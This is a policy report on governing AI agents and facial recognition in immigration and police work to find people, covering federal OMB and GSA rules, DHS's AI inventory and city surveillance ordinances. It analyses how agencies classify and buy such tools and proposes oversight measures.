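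When a lead passes from one office to another, the officers who receive it may not be told that it came from software. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on an email list of police and private investigators had run the suspect's image through facial recognition. A bank investigator told police in one county that the match came from software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. If officers in those two counties didn't know that software had produced the lead, they could hardly have applied a rule about such leads.

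Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Williams and campaigns against police use of facial recognition. They count 14 publicly known wrongful arrests, including three in 2025, in New York, Tennessee and Florida. The man arrested in New York was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. A settlement now requires Detroit police to have evidence beyond a match and a photo lineup before they seek an arrest warrant, and Indiana has a similar law.

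The comparison with facial recognition is imperfect because facial recognition suggests who someone is, while an agent suggests where a person is. Officers can check an address by watching who comes out of the house. A wrong address is less likely than a wrong identification to lead to months in jail, but it can still bring armed officers to a stranger's door.

### Does an officer's review make an agent safe?

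The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A person checks every lead before officers act on it.
2. That person can tell a wrong lead from a right one.
3. That person rejects the leads that look wrong.
4. The agent does no harm before the check.

If all four were true, the agent's mistakes would cost the agency some staff time and do little harm to anyone else.

Agencies can fairly point out to critics that officers already visit wrong addresses because databases are out of date and analysts misread them. An agent that cited its sources might make reviewers better at their work. Worledge and colleagues tested this with an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to highlighted passages in the court file. The 66 law students in their experiment were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant than without it. The gains were largest for requirements that called for a long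 search through documents, and an agent would take over that same kind of search in skip tracing.

An agency can easily require people to check every lead, but each person may rely on another to catch mistakes. In an earlier Detroit case, a trained state examiner wrongly picked Robert Williams from hundreds of possible matches. A state police spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the state relies on investigators to corroborate its leads, but the investigators had arrested Williams partly because of the examiner's finding.

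A reviewer may not be able to recognise a wrong lead. Relins and Birks argue that officers can oversee a narrow tool because they add context to its score, but that general-purpose AI does the analysis itself. A reviewer has to repeat that analysis to find a mistake in it, which uses up the time the software saved. ICE allows three hours for a normal-priority lead, so repeating the work for 8,000 files would take 24,000 hours at that rate.

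The Los Angeles results suggest that this objection is overstated, since the students could check a highlighted passage faster than they could find it. But they worked with a closed file and a fixed list of requirements. An agent looking for a person decides which records to open, and a reviewer who checks its citations won't learn of a newer lease that the agent never looked for. So citations should help reviewers catch misread records much more than missing ones.

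Reviewers who notice a problem also need to be willing to reject the lead. A contractor that earns a bonus for finding someone within seven days may lose that bonus if its reviewer rejects a lead, and an officer with an arrest quota has a reason to try a doubtful address. Agencies could reduce this pressure by paying contractors as much for a justified rejection as for a confirmed address.

Some of the harm comes before the check. By the time a reviewer opens the file, the agent has already searched the sister's utility account, followed her car and listed her as an associate. Rejecting the address doesn't undo any of that, and it may lead the agent to look up more relatives.

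Agencies could still get better results by showing reviewers the evidence before the agent's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI assistance for checking factual claims, in cases where the AI was unsure. Only one kind, which showed people the evidence and search results but not the AI's verdict, helped them when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Stewart and Kukucka similarly suggest hiding a system's scores until the user has recorded a decision. A reviewer of addresses could read the utility records and license plate sightings, write down where the person probably lives, and only then see the agent's answer.

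Stewart and Kukucka also recommend adding known-innocent faces to lists of candidates, to reveal how often users make mistakes. An agency could do the same with addresses by mixing 100 files with addresses it knows are wrong into the batch of 8,000. At five minutes each, these would add just over eight hours of work. If reviewers approved 50 of them, and the planted files resembled the agent's real errors, the agency would have evidence that reviewers were missing about half of those errors.

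## Procurement rules and risk classification

An agency can most easily demand tests, records and time for reviewers before it signs a contract, because the vendor still wants the sale. On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal spending and management, issued the two main sets of AI rules for US federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. Neither applies to city or county police.

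### Which uses count as high-impact

M-25-21, which OMB published under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies its strictest requirements only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A visit by immigration officers plainly affects someone's liberty and privacy, so disputes about tools that locate people are usually about whether the tool's output was a "principal basis" for the visit.

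The definition's phrase "a principal basis" also allows a decision to have several such bases, but M-25-22 restates it as "the primary basis", which allows only one. An agency that wants fewer of its tools to meet the definition has a reason to prefer the wording in M-25-22.

M-25-21 also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. For law enforcement, these include identifying criminal suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media, matching faces or fingerprints, tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces, and "physical location-monitoring or tracking of individuals". The agent that followed a man by tracking his sister's car would fall under at least two of these.

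The presumption is weaker than it looks, because the list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official who thinks a tool plays a supporting role can argue that the presumption doesn't apply, or that it applies but is rebutted for the same reason. But pointing to a human reviewer should not be enough, because under the memo AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and its risks count even if it "merely informs" a decision.

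For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency that can't see the model or its data must test it another way, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers.
- Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
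- Monitor the AI for poor performance and harm after deployment.
- Train the people who use it.
- Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm.
- Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback.

The appeal is the hardest of these to apply to an address search, because the person affected usually learns of the search when officers arrive. Testing and monitoring matter more for these searches because they can happen before officers go to the address.

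Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

An agency can also keep a tool running without following all the practices. If an official decides that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition, the official writes down why and notifies the agency's chief AI officer. This determination removes all seven duties. A waiver is harder to get, because the chief AI officer must personally find that a particular practice would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The memo also exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible.

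Agencies are supposed to publish a summary and justification of every determination and waiver, but a determination takes much less work than a waiver, and agencies seem to prefer it. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, for a document-search tool at a national laboratory.

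### What a federal AI contract must contain

OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), turns some of these duties into contract terms. A contract must permanently bar the vendor from training commercial or public AI on non-public agency data, or on the system's outputs from that data, without the agency's explicit consent. The vendor may collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it.

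The contract must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must run its evaluations on test data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles real cases as closely as possible. If the vendor does the testing instead, it must report the results in enough detail for someone else to verify them. These are strong terms for a product that scores addresses, because they would let an agency find out how reliable a score of 77 is.

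Other terms guard against vendor lock-in, where changing suppliers becomes too expensive. They include clear pricing, data in a form another company can use, and rights to code and models produced under the contract. Lock-in affects oversight because an agency that can't afford to leave a vendor can't credibly threaten to cancel over a high error rate.

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. ICE issued its skip-tracing solicitation in November 2025, late enough for the memo to apply. ICE began using ELITE, the Palantir map tool, in June 2025, so the memo would probably apply to that contract only when ICE next extends it.

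OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) has since added terms for language models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance with its principles in their contracts and to let staff report outputs that violate them. The principles mainly concern factual accuracy and ideological neutrality, and they do not set an acceptable error rate for addresses.

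A more practical change came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies share. Its new AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend use of a language model at any time, and that the contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists "agentic" systems among the products covered. But the clause belongs to GSA's own contracting rules, so it does not automatically apply to contracts that ICE signs on its own.

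### How the Department of Homeland Security applied the rules

Federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year. The inventory that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in January 2026 had 238 entries. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 55 high-impact uses, 134 that were not high-impact, and 49 that DHS had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. By this count, DHS exempted 49 of the 104 uses that it had classified as high-impact or presumed to be so. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted only active uses and found 51, 108 and 46 in the same categories.

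That share is large, but it does not prove that DHS was avoiding the rules. The presumptions are broad enough to cover some fairly harmless biometric tools, such as one that checks whether an uploaded photograph is suitable for a work-permit card. DHS's usual explanation was that the AI only supported a decision. Readers have to judge that explanation one tool at a time, often from a paragraph or less.

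Some tools were never presumed to be high-impact. DHS lists its *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* as simply "not high-impact", although the tool uses a language model to summarise tips from the public and help staff identify urgent ones. A tip about a dangerous person could wait because the model miscategorised it. M-25-21 covers this kind of risk, even when software "silently declines to take an action".

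Officials elsewhere have read the definition just as narrowly. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use, and ICE had labelled its résumé-screening tool high-impact in January.

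Hendrix also found that more than 80% of the inventory's risk-management fields appeared to be empty, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to fill in most of those fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. DHS could have left most of them blank for the 183 entries outside the high-impact category, or 77% of the total, without omitting a required field. The entries for individual high-impact tools are better evidence than the overall percentage.

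Immigration officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to photograph a person's face or fingerprints and search for a match in government records. DHS's January 2026 entry on ICE's use of the app, *Mobile Fortify*, dates that use from 20 May 2025. Eight months later, the entry listed testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback as in progress. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential effects because it planned to do so in the impact assessment.

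The entry also shows how responsibility can be lost when one agency uses models that another runs. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, runs the matching models with technology from the company NEC. ICE has no contract with NEC and did not test or evaluate the models, though it could have tested the app on photographs of people whose identities it already knew. Hendrix cites a case reported by 404 Media in which the app misidentified the same woman twice during a raid.

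Privacy rules did not lead to a new assessment of the app either. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), an internal DHS review concluded that the app required a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided existing documents were sufficient.

DHS then missed the April deadline for updating its public inventory. A partial government shutdown of more than 50 days may explain some of the delay, but FedScoop noted that agencies had known about broadly similar requirements since March 2024, under the Biden administration. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment, which shows that a large department could do the paperwork in time. The comparison isn't perfect, because many of its tools are medical and hospitals are used to testing equipment.

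DHS published its updated AI inventory in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department generally filled in the risk-management sections for high-impact uses. It also reclassified an airport-screening tool as high-impact and gave useful details about a translation tool, including its vendor and risks. But the translation tool had been used in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

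Other changes removed information. CBP had filled in the safeguard fields for a mobile identity tool for travellers. In July, DHS reclassified the tool as not high-impact without giving a reason, and erased CBP's entries. The lack of a reason appears to conflict with M-25-21, which generally requires a public justification for each determination. DHS had been more open about its earlier inventory, for which DHS (2024) explained how the department decided whether presumed high-impact uses qualified.

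ICE also moved its licence-plate analysis tool from deployed back to pilot status and deleted all the safeguard fields, which had read "in-progress". According to MeriTalk, DHS had reported in January that the tool still lacked an adequate fail-safe. The tool had been in operation since September 2025, so calling it a pilot ten months later needs an explanation. The exemption could be legitimate if ICE had reduced the tool to a small trial, but officers may have been using it as before under a new label. FedScoop found no justification that would let the public tell which was true.

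The same update retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which the agency had used since February 2019. The score rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while ICE monitored them outside detention. Officers could consider it when deciding how closely to supervise someone. The new rules may not be the reason for its removal. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and a Brookings Institution researcher guessed that the score hadn't helped.

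### Was ELITE high-impact?

DHS determined that ELITE, which displays possible deportation targets and scores their addresses, is not high-impact. DHS gave three reasons in its January inventory entry: the AI outputs only "normalized" addresses, meaning addresses in a standard format; officers review that output before acting; and enforcement decisions depend on a full investigation, not on the AI alone.

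The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the entry. Under "System Outputs", DHS describes "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses", which officers sort and share between offices to coordinate operations. Officers learn from an enriched lead whom to look for and where, and a standardised address is only one part of that lead.

The second reason is not sufficient under M-25-21, because a tool can be high-impact even when people oversee it. The third is stronger, because an address that an officer confirms with fresh surveillance may contribute little to the final decision. But 404 Media reports in *ELITE* that ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain may live. In that use, the addresses determine which streets seem worth raiding before any officer investigates a particular home.

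DHS has not published what share of the addresses on the map come from AI extraction rather than straight from government databases. Its classification would be easier to defend if that share were 2% than if it were 60%.

The disagreement is about whether officials should assess the language model, the whole product, or the workflow that ends with officers going to someone's home. Suppose a 2019 arrest record gives a man's address as Oak Street, and he moved away in 2022. The language model copies the address correctly, so officials assessing only the model would find no error. Officials assessing the product would ask how ELITE scored an old address and whether the map showed its age. Officials assessing the workflow would also ask whether officers noticed the address was old, and how often they disturbed the family who live there now.

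M-25-21 gives DHS some support for looking only at the model, because it applies to the functions of a system that use AI, not automatically to the whole system. If it automatically covered whole systems, adding a language model that corrects spelling could turn an entire case-management system into high-impact AI, and officials would spend months reviewing a trivial feature.

But the same sentence also covers functions that are "reliant on AI". A map that displays addresses found by a language model relies on that model for at least those addresses. OMB's inventory instructions support this reading, since they define a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to carry out its mission or improve its decisions. Extracting text from an arrest record is a step in that scenario, and its purpose is to find people to arrest.

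Officials would do best to classify the workflow and then test its parts separately. They could decide whether AI is a principal basis by asking what would have happened without its output. For example, ICE could take 500 past visits and remove the addresses that only the language model had found. If officers would still have gone to 490 of the same homes, the model had little influence. If 200 visits would not have happened, it would be hard to argue that the AI was incidental.

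Even that approach could miss the confidence score. M-25-21's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. If a fixed formula calculates ELITE's score from the source and age of an address, the score may not legally count as AI, although it could influence officers more than the extraction does. A workflow review could include the score because officers rely on it, whatever technology produces it.

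DHS would have a harder time exempting the agent in the invented batch. That agent selects the records, draws the inference and delivers a specific address, so DHS couldn't describe its work as formatting. DHS would have to argue that human review is so thorough that the agent's answer is no longer a principal basis for the visit, which would be hard to argue honestly when reviewers spend five minutes on each file.

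### Purchases that escape review

How an agency buys an AI system can matter as much as how it classifies the system's risk. M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses "incidentally", which includes AI the contractor chooses to use when the contract does not require it. ICE's skip-tracing solicitation allowed both automated and manual searching. A company could therefore argue that its use of AI was incidental even if its agent found all 8,000 addresses.

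There are good arguments against that reading. M-25-22 separately directs agencies to set privacy terms when a contractor uses AI to process federal information about identifiable people, and ICE's exported case files contain such information. M-25-21 covers AI used "on behalf of" an agency, and OMB's instructions require agencies to list AI that a third party developed or bought for them. But M-25-22 lets each agency decide whether vendors must disclose their use of AI, so if ICE doesn't ask, it may not know that it has any AI to list.

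GSA nearly closed this gap in its own contracts. Its March 2026 draft clause covered AI that a contractor used to perform a contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). After companies objected to parts of the drafts, GSA limited the final version to AI that the government is buying. That version generally excludes tools that contractors use internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Companies therefore don't have to report every use of an email assistant, but an agency can buy the results of an AI search without most of the conditions that would apply if it bought the software.

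Subcontractors make this harder, because an agent might use one company's language model, another's address database and a third's licence-plate records. GSA requires the main contractor to pass GSA's terms down to subcontractors that do AI work with government data. A broker that only answers the agent's searches may not think it is doing AI work, even though the agent has sent it a name and a phone number from an ICE file. The same confusion can arise inside government, as it did with Mobile Fortify.

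When an agency uses a tool on a free trial, it has no contract in which to set terms. M-25-21 still applies to AI that an agency uses without paying, but its pilot exemption requires a certificate from the chief AI officer, who in practice has to know about the trial first. Contracting staff, who might ask about testing or data retention, have no purchase to approve. An officer who uploads a list of names to a trial account could therefore give the vendor sensitive data without any of M-25-22's protections.

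Sole-source awards go to one company without competition. The AI rules still apply, but the agency loses the chance to test competing products on the same cases. Rival companies could respond to ICE's plan to buy Pen-Link's AI assistant, but the public had no similar opportunity to question whether ICE should buy it.

Task orders let an agency sign a broad contract first and order specific work later, often with much less public information. M-25-22 applies when an agency awards a new contract or extends an old one, but does not mention new task orders. In August 2026, ICE issued skip-tracing orders that sharply increased the work under contracts it had already signed. A sensible rule would require a new risk assessment whenever an order adds a data source, changes the software's task or greatly increases the number of people affected.

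Competitors can challenge some purchases, but their interests differ from those of the people whose data the agents search. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest may protest. If the protest succeeds, the agency usually has to evaluate the bids again or reopen the competition. The agency might then replace the original vendor's address-finding agent with the protester's, which could be just as inaccurate.

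Bid protests can expose bad purchasing decisions, and a rival company may understand a product's weaknesses better than the agency does. But protective orders often restrict the most useful documents to lawyers and approved experts. A company also generally cannot protest a task order from a civilian agency such as ICE at the Government Accountability Office unless the order exceeds $10 million, and ICE's August orders averaged about $4.1 million.

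The people in the files have no equivalent procedure. OMB stated in M-25-21 that the memo gives the public no rights of their own. A family that agents visit by mistake therefore can't sue simply because ICE skipped an impact assessment. OMB can press an agency to comply, but it did not publicly force DHS to meet the April deadline.

### Contract terms for the batch of 10,000

The federal terms could still be very useful if an agency put them into a contract for the invented batch, but several would need additions because OMB and GSA wrote them for AI in general.

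| Public term | How it could apply to the batch |
|---|---|
| Private test data (OMB) | The agency hides 500 people with known addresses among the 10,000 names |
| Performance standard for new versions (OMB) | The vendor repeats the test before it changes the agent's model |
| Limits on data retention and training (OMB) | The vendor deletes names, addresses and associates when the work ends, and never trains commercial AI on them without consent |
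| Portable data (OMB) | The agency receives files that a new vendor can use, so it need not search for the same relatives again |
| Acknowledgement of uncertainty (Will) | The agent reports records that point to a different address |
| Right to suspend (Will) | The agency stops the searches as soon as it finds a serious pattern of errors |

The hidden test would be especially useful because it would give the agency its own measure of accuracy before it sent anyone to the other addresses. If the agent returned addresses for 400 of the 500 test cases and 340 were right, its measured accuracy would be 85%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The agency could also compare the results with the confidence scores. Accuracy in real searches might be lower, because people whom officers have already found are probably easier to locate than people they haven't.

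Seven days is too long to wait for notice of a serious change to an agent. A contractor handling 50,000 names a month could process more than 11,000 in that time, which is more than the hypothetical batch. When an agent is used to locate people, the vendor should have to give notice before changing the model, and pause if the new version fails the hidden test. M-25-22 encourages agencies to consider advance notice of new features but does not require it.

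According to Wiley Rein's summary, GSA's definition of the data a system produces excludes technical information generated by the system and proprietary data from third parties. A vendor might argue that these exclusions cover the agent's record of its searches and the broker records behind an address, which a reviewer needs most. A contract for this batch should explicitly require the vendor to deliver both.

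An agency would need to write its own protections for the associates, who could account for as many as 24,000 entries in the batch. The federal terms limit what the vendor can do with agency data, but not how many relatives the agent may investigate. The agency could forbid searches of relatives until searches of ordinary records have failed, require an officer's approval for each search of a relative, and make the vendor delete the records of associates who did not help locate anyone. It could also withhold a bonus until someone independent of the vendor had confirmed the address.

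## Local surveillance ordinances

City and county police fall outside OMB's rules, but in some cities they have to follow a surveillance ordinance.

Oakland, California, has one of the strictest local surveillance ordinances. The ordinance grew out of a plan for a "Domain Awareness Center" that would combine camera feeds from around the city. According to CityLab (2019), emails revealed that the project's real purpose was to spy on protesters, and the city scaled it back. A committee that wrote rules for the centre then advised the council to create something permanent, because the technology would keep changing and police would find new uses for it.

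### From proposal to lawsuit

Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) defines surveillance technology as any software or device "used, designed, or primarily intended" to collect, retain, analyse, process or share information, including location data, that could be associated with a person or group. The definition excludes ordinary office equipment and police case-management systems unless surveillance technology is added to them.

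City staff who want such a tool must write an impact report and a use policy. The report describes how the tool works, what it costs, which data and algorithms it uses, how it could affect civil rights, and what the alternatives are. The policy sets binding rules on who may use the tool, for what purpose, how long they may keep the data, and who else may see it.

The city's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews both documents and makes a recommendation, but it can't block the purchase. The council then holds a public hearing. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. Staff must report every year on how they used the tool, whom they shared data with, and any violations. The council can then end the tool's use.

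Anyone may ask a court to stop a violation. People whose information the city obtained unlawfully can also claim at least $1,000 each. If Oakland police had run the hypothetical batch of 10,000 names without approval, the 8,000 people they located and up to 24,000 associates could in theory claim $32 million, though few of them would learn that they were in a file.

Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017), San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) and the code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019) follow the same broad plan. San Francisco's voters and supervisors have since amended its code. New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, which New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025) strengthened, requires disclosure but no vote. In New York, police must publish a proposed policy 90 days before they use a new kind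 of technology, accept public comments for 45 days and then publish a final version.

| City | Who approves a new tool | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Council | Court orders; damages of at least $1,000 |
| Seattle | Council | Court orders for people whom a violation injured, after 90 days' notice |
| San Francisco | Board of Supervisors, but police can use the tool for a year before asking | Court orders, after 30 days' notice |
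| San Diego | Council | Damages of at least $1,000, unless the city fixes the violation within 30 days |
| New York | Police department | Audits by city investigators |

### What the votes have changed

Councils seem to approve most of what police ask for. Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* divides technologies into five groups, and the council approved the final reports for all five. The register would not include any tools that police decided not to request because they expected the council to reject them, so the ordinance may have prevented more surveillance than the register suggests.

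Most new products never need a council vote. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers 104 technologies and projects that the city reviewed over three months. Only the fire department's drones needed a new impact report. Another 13 products, all for the police, met the definition of surveillance technology, but officials decided that existing reports covered 11 of them and that two were exempt. One of the 11 was software for decrypting phones and computers, which officials considered similar to tools the council had already approved. The comparison may be reasonable, but the council approved different products.

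Residents can also struggle to influence the process. A working group of community members advises Seattle on these decisions, but the city's chief technology officer left all of its recommendations out of a letter to the council, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023). The officer said existing police policy or the impact reports already addressed them.

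Councils have had a clearer effect through the conditions they attach to their votes. When Seattle's council expanded police cameras in 2025, it unanimously adopted an amendment allowing a 60-day pause if anyone obtained the data for federal civil immigration enforcement, The Urbanist reported. Such a condition could matter more than a refusal because it still applies after the city buys the cameras.

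### Retreats and workarounds

In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the Board of Supervisors. After that, police may keep using it unless the board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy. Previously, police could not start using a technology until the board acted. Under Proposition E, an agent that searched 10,000 names a month could search 120,000 before any supervisor saw a policy for it.

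San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted ten to none in December 2024 to reduce its own oversight of surveillance technology. The *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) required regular reports only every two years after the first one, and removed the sections on annual costs, data sharing and the sources that software searched. For an AI agent, the list of sources would have been one of the most useful parts. The board also added a twice-yearly count of technologies still waiting for an approved policy, including those police were using under the one-year rule.

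San Diego passed its surveillance ordinance in 2022 after a controversy over undisclosed cameras in streetlights. In January 2024, the council voted 6–2 to narrow it, KPBS (2024) reported. The amendments exempted security cameras at public facilities, city staff on federal task forces, and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also use, according to Courthouse News.

City officials said the changes would give staff clear instructions and let necessary work continue. Seth Hall, a member of the coalition that helped write the original law, told Government Technology that his group called the changes "a wrecking ball". He and two other residents later sued the city under the ordinance, seeking money and a court order (Irani, Hall and Wahlstrom, 2024, *Verified Complaint for Damages and Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*).

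In 2023, New York's police introduced five technologies, including a robot dog and a device that fires GPS trackers onto cars, and extended old policies instead of writing new ones. The department described three of the five as "enhancements" to tools it already had, so the 90-day notice did not apply, according to City & State New York (2023).

The New York City Department of Investigation partly agreed in *Assessing NYPD's Compliance with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act* (2024). It accepted adding four of the five tools to existing policies, though it found those policies incomplete. It objected to the robot dog, which police had placed under a policy for "situational awareness cameras", and warned that grouping such different tools could shield some of them from public scrutiny.

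The criticism had some effect. A deputy police commissioner told the council in February 2025 that the department would give the robot dog its own policy and split up some other policies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance with POST Act and IUP grouping practices* (2025). That April, the council passed amendments requiring a separate policy for any technology with a different function. But the inspectors can't force police to accept their advice. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) tracks 275 recommendations to police on all subjects, of which police fully implemented 159 and rejected 47.

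A 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes and required police to report its use to the city council. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, had been scanning faces on live street cameras and sending automatic alerts to officers' phones for about two years. Police left the resulting arrests out of their reports to the council, so its members could hardly enforce limits on searches they didn't know about. The police chief had paused the alerts in April, the month before the Post's report.

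### Why cities dropped Flock

Several cities ended contracts for Flock's licence-plate readers in 2025 and 2026, often after learning that outside agencies had searched their data. Surveillance ordinances do not seem to have been the main cause.

Austin, Texas, had no general surveillance ordinance when it let its contract with Flock lapse in mid-2025. Residents had objected to the contract, and the city manager had withdrawn the proposed renewal. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract in August 2025 after a state audit found that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Santa Cruz and Mountain View, California, ended theirs in early 2026.

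Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a surveillance ordinance, and its council voted to pause the city's Flock cameras in October 2025. The city cancelled the contract in December after Flock installed two cameras without its permission. That same month, Oakland's council approved a new Flock contract worth about $2 million, even though the city has a stricter ordinance and its privacy commission had declined to endorse the plan. Denver's council rejected an extension of its city's Flock contract in May 2025, but the mayor later extended it without a council vote.

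Seattle, which uses a different supplier, offers more evidence that public pressure mattered. The council approved a 65-camera expansion under the ordinance in 2025. Katie Wilson opposed it while running for mayor, citing immigration enforcement and the privacy of transgender people. After winning, she paused the expansion and the plate readers on police cars in March 2026, and the council then gave her broader powers to pause camera programmes, according to The Center Square.

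These are a few well-known cases, and a count of every city might show a different pattern. Ordinances probably helped opponents in some places by giving them documents to read and a hearing to attend. But public anger about immigration enforcement explains more of the cancellations than the ordinances do, and that anger may not extend to an AI agent searching utility records, because residents can't see it the way they can see a camera on a pole.

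### Four hard cases

Councils wrote most of these laws with cameras, drones and plate readers in mind. Whether a council would have to vote on an AI agent depends on a few words in its ordinance. The table gives the most likely answers for local police.

| Must the council vote first? | Oakland | Seattle | San Francisco | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software update adds an agent to an approved product | Probably | Yes, if the change is "material" | No, police have a year | Probably not |
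| An agent searches only approved databases | Probably | Yes, if its main purpose is surveillance | No, police have a year | Probably not |
| Police buy searches by the name from a contractor | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| A federal agency uses its own agent in the city | No | No | No | No |

In one scenario, a vendor adds an agent to a plate-reader product that the council approved three years ago. The agent can go from a plate to the car's owner, then to the owner's sister, and then to a house. The police have bought nothing new, and the product's name is the same.

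Seattle's ordinance deals most directly with upgrades to surveillance technology. It requires an updated impact report for "any material change in surveillance capabilities, such as through technology upgrades", and the council must approve any material update to a report. Routine updates that "do not materially upgrade surveillance capabilities" are exempt. If a security patch also adds a new capability, police may install the patch but generally can't use the capability until the council approves it.

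An update that adds an agent that follows a family from record to record is surely a material change, but city officials make the first judgement, and they can do so only if they know about the update. The council can overrule them if they wrongly decide that a product isn't surveillance technology. The city used the procedure for material changes in June 2025, when it updated its report on GPS tracking devices.

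Oakland requires a council vote before staff use existing technology "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location not previously approved". If the council approved searches that an officer types in, software that generates its own searches is a new manner of use, though police might argue that they are still searching for license plates, only faster. San Francisco's wording is almost the same, but Proposition E gives police a year before they have to submit a policy.

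San Diego also requires a vote on a new manner of use, but it exempts software that police use to "analyze approved or exempted surveillance technology and its associated data". An agent that interprets plate sightings fits that exemption well. If the update expanded the product's capabilities, staff would have to list it in an annual report, but police might have used the agent for months by then. The exemption applies less clearly if the agent also collects new information from the internet, because that goes beyond analysis.

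New York's council would not vote on an AI agent in any case. Under the 2025 amendments, police need a new policy and 90 days' notice for a distinct technology, and technologies are distinct "where they differ in function". Otherwise, police need only add to an existing policy. In 2024, the city's inspectors accepted such an addition for a phone app that displays police database records about a place when an officer points the camera at it. Police could cite that decision if they added an agent to an existing policy, though the app did not choose which records to pursue.

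The second agent searches only databases that police may already use. Joining their records can reveal where someone sleeps even if no single database does, so an official could be wrong to assume that nothing new needs approval. Oakland's definition covers software that analyses information, and its voting rule covers new uses of the information an approved tool provides. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC Sept 3 Meeting Packet* includes a draft policy for Coplink, a platform for searching police data, so the city has already treated this kind of software as subject to review.

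Seattle City Council has likewise voted on software for the city's police real-time crime centre, in *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation*. But Seattle's definition of surveillance technology covers only technology "designed or primarily intended to be used for the purpose of surveillance". That could exclude a general-purpose AI agent designed for office work, even if a detective used it to find people. Oakland, San Francisco and San Diego avoid this problem by including technology that is "used" for surveillance, whatever its designers intended.

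In San Diego, the agent would probably escape review under the same exemption for analysis. The city also exempts motor-vehicle records, criminal-history databases and databases that other government agencies control. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) reports that databases no longer need public review. The agent, itself probably exempt, could therefore combine data from several exempt sources.

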